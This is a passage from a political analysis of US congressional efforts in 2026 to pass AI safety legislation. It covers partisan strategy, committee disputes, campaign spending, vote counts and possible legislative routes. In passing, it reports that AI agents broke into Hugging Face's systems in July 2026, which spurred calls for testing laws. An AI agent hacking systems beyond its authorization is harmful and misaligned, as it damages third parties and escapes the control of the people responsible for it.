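Democrats can also make AI safeguards a partisan issue. Hickenlooper wrote that a new committee on AI would help by "positioning Democrats as the party Americans trust to act in their best interests". Slotkin told Popli, "Republicans had their shot and they did absolutely nothing." Both senators want Republican votes, but a Republican who reads these remarks could conclude that Democrats would use a successful AI law against him in 2028.

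A party that benefits from an issue may also be tempted to leave it unresolved. In his 1995 book *Strategic Disagreement*, John Gilmour describes how politicians reject a compromise because they expect to gain more from continuing the argument. Democrats who expect to win the White House in 2028 could decide to wait two years for a stronger law. If their warnings about AI are correct, waiting would be riskier than it is on most issues.

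An immediate pause on advanced models, which Slotkin and Sanders both want, is too large a demand to pass because it would lose many of the Republicans who might accept testing. Supporters of a pause could reply that a drastic demand makes a modest one look reasonable. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested a version of this idea in experiments published in 2022. People became more supportive of a moderate group when another group in the same movement used radical tactics, but not when the other group only had a more radical agenda. Sanders has a radical agenda but uses conventional tactics, so this evidence suggests he doesn't help Trahan much. The experiments measured the views of ordinary people, though, and senators bargaining over a bill may behave differently.

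Symbolic action is a subtler danger because it can satisfy the demand for real action. Sanders's emergency declaration changed no law, as Gioino pointed out, but it probably did little harm, since nobody could mistake it for a solution. The White House accord is more likely to satisfy that demand, because a senator asked why Congress has done nothing can now answer that the companies have signed an agreement.

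### September 2026 as a test

In September 2026, public alarm about AI was about as high as advocates could have hoped. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, current and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic were warning that the companies' products could end humanity, and large majorities in polls wanted guardrails. Both chambers already had bills to consider, but Congress had not held a vote, which suggests that public attention alone is not enough to pass a law.

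Solender reported on September 15 that Hawley and Blumenthal had written to congressional leaders asking for a vote on their testing bill. The two senators wrote that the recent hacks had "removed lingering doubts" about what AI agents could do to the country's networks. Hawley told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some of this testing informally, which he thought was good, and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it".

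Speaker Mike Johnson responded to the general demand the same day. "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," he said of the companies, adding that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill doesn't contain a moratorium, so he was answering Sanders rather than its sponsors. Johnson had already signaled that the House would not act before a six-week recess that ended after Election Day.

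The Senate's leaders were less dismissive. John Thune thought his bill with Amy Klobuchar was the "right approach" but was unsure whether it would get "any traction", and his deputy did not expect a vote. Thom Tillis, a retiring North Carolina Republican, rejected Trump's claim that the danger was a hoax. But he wanted the industry to write its own rules first and Congress to put some of them into law later. The White House accord proposed a similar approach two weeks afterward.

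*The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* (Nix, 2026) reported that by September 25 lawmakers were under growing pressure but agreed on little about what to do. On September 29, Cruz blocked Warner's attempt to pass a testing bill by unanimous consent, negotiations among Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune stalled, and Trump announced the accord. Congress passed no AI safety law that month.

Several obstacles can be ruled out as the main cause. The public did not oppose safeguards. No safety bill reached a vote to end debate, so the 60-vote threshold did not defeat one. Lack of time better explains the inaction in September, but Congress returned after the election and still had not passed a safety law by early December, though it had time in those weeks to negotiate new limits on chip sales to China.

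Disputes between committees slowed the work, but congressional leaders could have bypassed the committees, as they do when they want a vote badly enough. A Senate majority leader can use the chamber's rules to place a bill on the calendar without a committee vote, and House majority leaders can bring up a bill that no committee has approved.

In the House, the obstacle was Speaker Johnson. The FRONTIER Act had a full text and sponsors from both parties, but he did not want to bring it up. Supporters could not easily have bypassed him with a discharge petition, because a bill must first spend 30 legislative days in committee and the FRONTIER Act was probably too new.

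In the Senate, by contrast, Thune wanted a bill and controlled the schedule, but he and his fellow negotiators could not agree on one. In Kingdon's terms, the Senate had a recognized problem and many proposals, but the people in charge had not settled on one before the policy window opened.

Trump's opposition made both obstacles worse. A Republican leader has little reason to divide his party over a bill that a Republican president would probably veto. But Trump's opposition can't be the whole explanation, because Schumer also failed to pass a law in 2023 and 2024, under a president who wanted safeguards. Republicans controlled the House then, and neither party had agreed on a text.

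### The laws that did pass

The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 shows how an AI-related bill can become law. Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced it in June 2024 after meeting teenagers whose classmates had used AI to make fake nude pictures of them. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent that December, but the House did not act before the Congress ended. The sponsors reintroduced it in 2025, when the Senate again passed it without objection and the House passed it 409 to 2. Melania Trump campaigned for the bill, and President Trump signed it in May.

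Its sponsors had several advantages that sponsors of frontier-model bills lack. The victims could describe what had happened to them. Meta, Google and other large platforms supported the bill, and hardly anyone would defend the conduct it banned. It also did not override state laws or create an agency. Even so, the bill took 11 months and two Congresses to pass.

Presidential involvement did not split the parties this time, although Frances Lee found that it tends to. This may be partly because the first lady led the campaign and because Democrats had co-written the bill before Trump returned to office. To deny him a victory, they would have had to oppose their own proposal.

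Solender says the parties mostly cooperate on major laws after a crisis and gives three examples from 2021 and 2022, when Congress was recovering from the pandemic and the January 6 attack on the Capitol.

| Law | Senate vote | Republican senators in favor | House vote | President's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure law, November 2021 | 69–30 | 19 | 228–206 | Biden in favor |
| Gun safety law, June 2022 | 65–33 | 15 | 234–193 | Biden in favor |
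| Semiconductor and research law, August 2022 | 64–33 | 17 | 243–187 | Biden in favor |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, May 2025 | Unanimous consent | No recorded vote | 409–2 | Trump in favor |

The infrastructure and semiconductor laws are poor guides to the prospects of an AI safety law because they spent money. A senator could vote for $1.2 trillion in infrastructure and then open a bridge at home. Safety rules for AI companies give senators nothing similar to show voters, who can't see a disaster that testing prevented.

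The gun law is a closer match because it restricted something a powerful lobby defends. On May 24, 2022, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Chris Murphy, the Connecticut Democrat who has since joined Hawley on AI liability, negotiated with the Texas Republican John Cornyn. They dropped the assault weapons ban Biden wanted and settled on longer background checks for buyers under 21 and money for mental health and school safety. Biden signed the law a month after the shooting.

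A similar effort had failed nine years earlier. After a gunman killed 26 people at an elementary school in Newtown, Connecticut, Barack Obama made background checks a leading priority and campaigned for them around the country. In April 2013 a bipartisan proposal won 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 it needed. Pat Toomey, the Republican who co-wrote it, later said that some of his colleagues had not wanted to be seen helping Obama. In 2022 Biden left most of the bargaining to the senators. The two efforts aren't fully comparable, because the 2013 proposal covered more gun sales, but Toomey's account fits Frances Lee's theory well.

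All four laws in the table had the president's support. Congress moved an unwilling president in November 2025, after Thomas Massie and Ro Khanna used a discharge petition to force a House vote on releasing the government's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Trump had fought the petition for months, but he reversed himself days before the vote, when he was clearly going to lose. The House passed the bill 427–1 and he signed it. That required many Republican voters to care so much about the subject that their representatives feared those voters more than they feared Trump. There is little sign yet that Republican voters care that much about AI models.

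### The votes in January 2027

Democrats will hold 56 seats and Republicans 44 when the new Senate meets, according to Thomas (2026) in *Mary Peltola projected to flip Alaska Senate seat, giving Democrats 56-44 majority*. The Democratic total includes independents such as Sanders who sit with the party. In the House, Democrats had won 260 seats by December 4, the largest majority for either party in more than 30 years, according to Lee (2026) in *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*. Two Louisiana seats were still open. Both runoffs were set for December 12, according to Skinner (2026) in *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*.

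| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed if every Democrat votes yes |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | None; up to 42 Democrats could vote no |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 4 |
| Pass a bill in the Senate after debate ends | 51 | None |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 30, or 28 if Democrats win both runoffs |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 |

These figures assume that every seat is filled, every member is present and Democrats are united, which they may not be. In June, Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described one group that wanted to compromise with Republicans and another that wanted sweeping regulation. If Sanders and two others voted against a bill they considered too weak, its sponsors would need seven Republicans instead of four to end debate.

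Finding four senators looks possible. Hawley wrote a testing bill, Jerry Moran of Kansas co-sponsored Romney's, John Kennedy of Louisiana was planning a kill switch bill in September, and Todd Young of Indiana wants a federal standard. But each has supported something different. For instance, Young wants Congress to replace many state laws, while Hawley would rather let people sue.

Finding 11 Republican senators would be much harder, and Democrats would also need about 30 House Republicans. Congress overrode one of Trump's ten vetoes in his first term. Most Republicans who might run in a primary again would want a very good reason to override a veto.

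Democrats could change the Senate's rules by majority vote and let most bills pass with 51 votes. This would not help much with AI while Trump is president, because a bill he vetoed would still need 67 votes. If he were willing to sign it, Democrats could probably find four Republican senators to support it without much difficulty. His decision therefore matters more than the 60-vote threshold.

A large House majority also weakens small factions. Michele Swers of Georgetown University told Chantelle Lee that small groups within a party can "wield a lot of influence" when its majority is narrow. With 42 votes to spare, Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, could pass a compromise without the most progressive members or the most cautious ones. He pointed to Trahan's work in September as an example of what his party was doing on AI. The House could pass a bill early in 2027, but the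 remaining steps to making it law would be harder.

Democratic majorities can also do some things without Republican support. Their committee chairs can call executives to testify and demand documents, which might reveal facts that make a bill easier to write.

### The fight over a new committee

In November, Senate Democrats were debating how to put guardrails in place quickly, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026). Much of that debate has been about which committee should do the work.

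A *select committee* belongs to one chamber, which decides its powers. A *joint committee* has members from both chambers. Most committees of either kind can hold hearings and write reports but can't send bills to the floor.

Hickenlooper proposed a select committee that would work alongside the existing ones and keep a "constant spotlight" on AI. Ruben Gallego had made a similar suggestion in September, as had Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico. Luján wanted a bipartisan panel to coordinate policy, according to *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026). Ted Lieu privately asked Democratic leaders for a House select committee.

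Van Hollen responded to Hickenlooper by proposing a bipartisan joint committee. Giella (2026) reports in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* that his plan also called for moving existing bipartisan bills through the Senate and giving current committees a larger role in overseeing the industry. An advantage of this plan was that Congress could pass bills without waiting for the new committee.

Slotkin (2026) would give a joint committee the most power. In a post on December 7, she called it the "first step" toward real guardrails and wanted it to have "full power to pass laws". No committee can pass a law, so she presumably means the power to send bills to the floor of both chambers, as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy could. That power made the atomic energy committee one of the strongest in the history of Congress. It also grew close to the nuclear industry, and Congress abolished it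 in 1977, partly because critics thought it cared more about promoting reactors than about their safety. An AI committee whose members spent years with the same few companies could also come to put promoting the industry ahead of safety.

Ted Cruz and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, object to a new committee. Cruz is a senior member of Commerce and Wyden of Finance, and both committees could lose some of their authority to the new one. A senator who has spent years gaining influence over technology or trade has a reason to protect that influence. There is also a public-spirited reason to object. A new committee has to hire staff and write its own rules, and unless the existing committees give up their claims to AI bills, it becomes one more group that can delay those bills.

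The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* takes the opposite view, arguing that the danger from AI that carries out AI research is serious and urgent enough for Congress to act decisively. The argument is strongest for subjects like this, which few members understand and no existing committee was designed to handle.

Democrats tried something similar with climate change in 2007, when House Speaker Nancy Pelosi created a select committee on global warming. To satisfy the chair of Energy and Commerce, she did not give it the power to write laws. It held dozens of hearings. Two years later the House voted 219 to 212 to pass a major climate bill written by Energy and Commerce. The select committee may have helped members learn the subject, but the bill still lacked the 60 votes it needed in the Senate, which never voted on it.

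Creating a committee would itself take votes. House Democrats could set up a select committee on their own in January, but Senate Republicans could use the same unlimited debate to block a resolution creating one, so Schumer might need four of their votes. If he can get them, he may prefer to ask those senators to vote for a bill instead.

### Campaign money on both sides

Leading the Future, a network of political committees, announced in August 2025 that it had more than $100 million to spend. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It supports candidates from both parties who want light national rules in place of separate state laws. The first candidate it announced it would oppose was Alex Bores, the author of New York's frontier AI law.

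A rival network, Public First, supports candidates who favor safeguards. Two former members of Congress lead it: Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat who also runs ARI, and Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026. The money protects some supporters of safeguards, but makes it easier for David Sacks to describe their cause as Anthropic's business strategy.

The cryptocurrency industry showed in 2024 how such spending can work. Its main political committee and two affiliates spent more than $130 million, including about $40 million against Sherrod Brown, the Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. Most of the advertisements did not mention cryptocurrency. Brown lost, and in June 2025, 18 Senate Democrats joined most Republicans to pass a bill the industry wanted. Trump also supported the bill, so the spending does not fully explain the vote,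 but other senators had surely noticed Brown's defeat.

Some of Leading the Future's ads against Bores followed the same pattern. They attacked him for having worked at Palantir, which sells software to immigration authorities, rather than for his AI law. Ads like these warn politicians that regulating the industry could hurt their campaigns, but they don't make voters care more about AI.

Political scientists have found that campaign advertising persuades very few people in general elections. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments in 2018, and their best estimate of the average effect was zero. They found larger effects in some primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't rely on party labels to choose. The money is therefore most threatening to a Republican who supports safeguards and fears a primary challenger, or to a Democrat in a safe seat like the one Bores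 wanted.

Donations can also affect who gets to meet senior officials. In an earlier experiment by Kalla and Broockman, a political group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend if the group said the people coming were donors. This access helps both networks, and it would matter most after Congress had decided to act, when lobbyists could argue over thresholds and definitions that few voters follow.

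Both networks support candidates in both parties, so their spending might keep AI from becoming a purely partisan issue. Members of Congress have hardly voted on frontier AI, so there is little evidence yet of whether it will.

### The routes to a law, from easiest to hardest

The most promising way to pass AI safeguards is to include them in the annual defense bill. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, and members who dislike one section usually vote for the whole bill. To block the safeguards, Trump would have to veto the entire bill, including military pay and weapons. He vetoed the defense bill in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal a law that shields internet platforms from lawsuits. It was the only veto of his first term that Congress overrode.

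The bill for 2027 is probably too far along to add a requirement to test frontier models. The next realistic chance is the bill for 2028, which the armed services committees will begin writing in the spring of 2027. Jack Reed of Rhode Island, a sponsor of Romney's bill, has been the senior Democrat on the Senate committee and would normally become its chair.

Sponsors would still need the consent of the armed services leaders and of any other chair whose committee could claim jurisdiction over the subject, just as the chip measures needed Tim Scott's consent. NSA testing and rules for protecting model weights would fit a defense bill well, but a right for families to sue over a chatbot would not.

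A separate narrow bill, modeled on the TAKE IT DOWN Act, comes next. It would need either the support of four Republican senators or no objections at all, as well as Trump's signature. The GUARD Act, Hawley's bill on children and chatbots, has the best chance because the harm it addresses has visible victims and a committee approved it 22–0. The closest equivalent for frontier models would be a duty to report serious accidents. Nuala O'Connor, an expert on technology governance, told Newsweek that both parties seem to support safety requirements, possibly including independent tests and incident reports.

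A broad bargain like the FRONTIER Act would do more but be harder to pass. Its sponsors would have to reach a deal on state laws and win Trump's signature. A bill he could claim as his own would have a better chance than one Democrats presented as a rebuke to him.

A disaster could make any of these bills a priority, and supporters can prepare for that by having a text ready. Murphy and Cornyn reached a deal within weeks because Congress had been arguing over the same ideas for years. Legislators working on AI have had less time, and they had no agreed text to offer after the Hugging Face break-in. A bill written in the few weeks after a catastrophe might also be badly targeted or much harsher than one written now.

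Overriding a veto ranks below all of these because, even if every Democrat voted for it, it would need the votes of 11 Republican senators and about 30 House Republicans. It becomes plausible only if Trump vetoes a popular bill after something has gone badly wrong, or if the safeguards are part of a bill that Republicans strongly want for other reasons.

Sanders's ban on superintelligence would be the hardest to pass. Few Republicans have shown interest in it, and many Democrats would have to change their minds. He could still get a hearing in 2027, and perhaps a vote if Schumer thought it useful to make every senator take a position. The ban would probably not become law until a president was willing to sign it, which means January 20, 2029 at the earliest unless Trump changes his mind or leaves office early.
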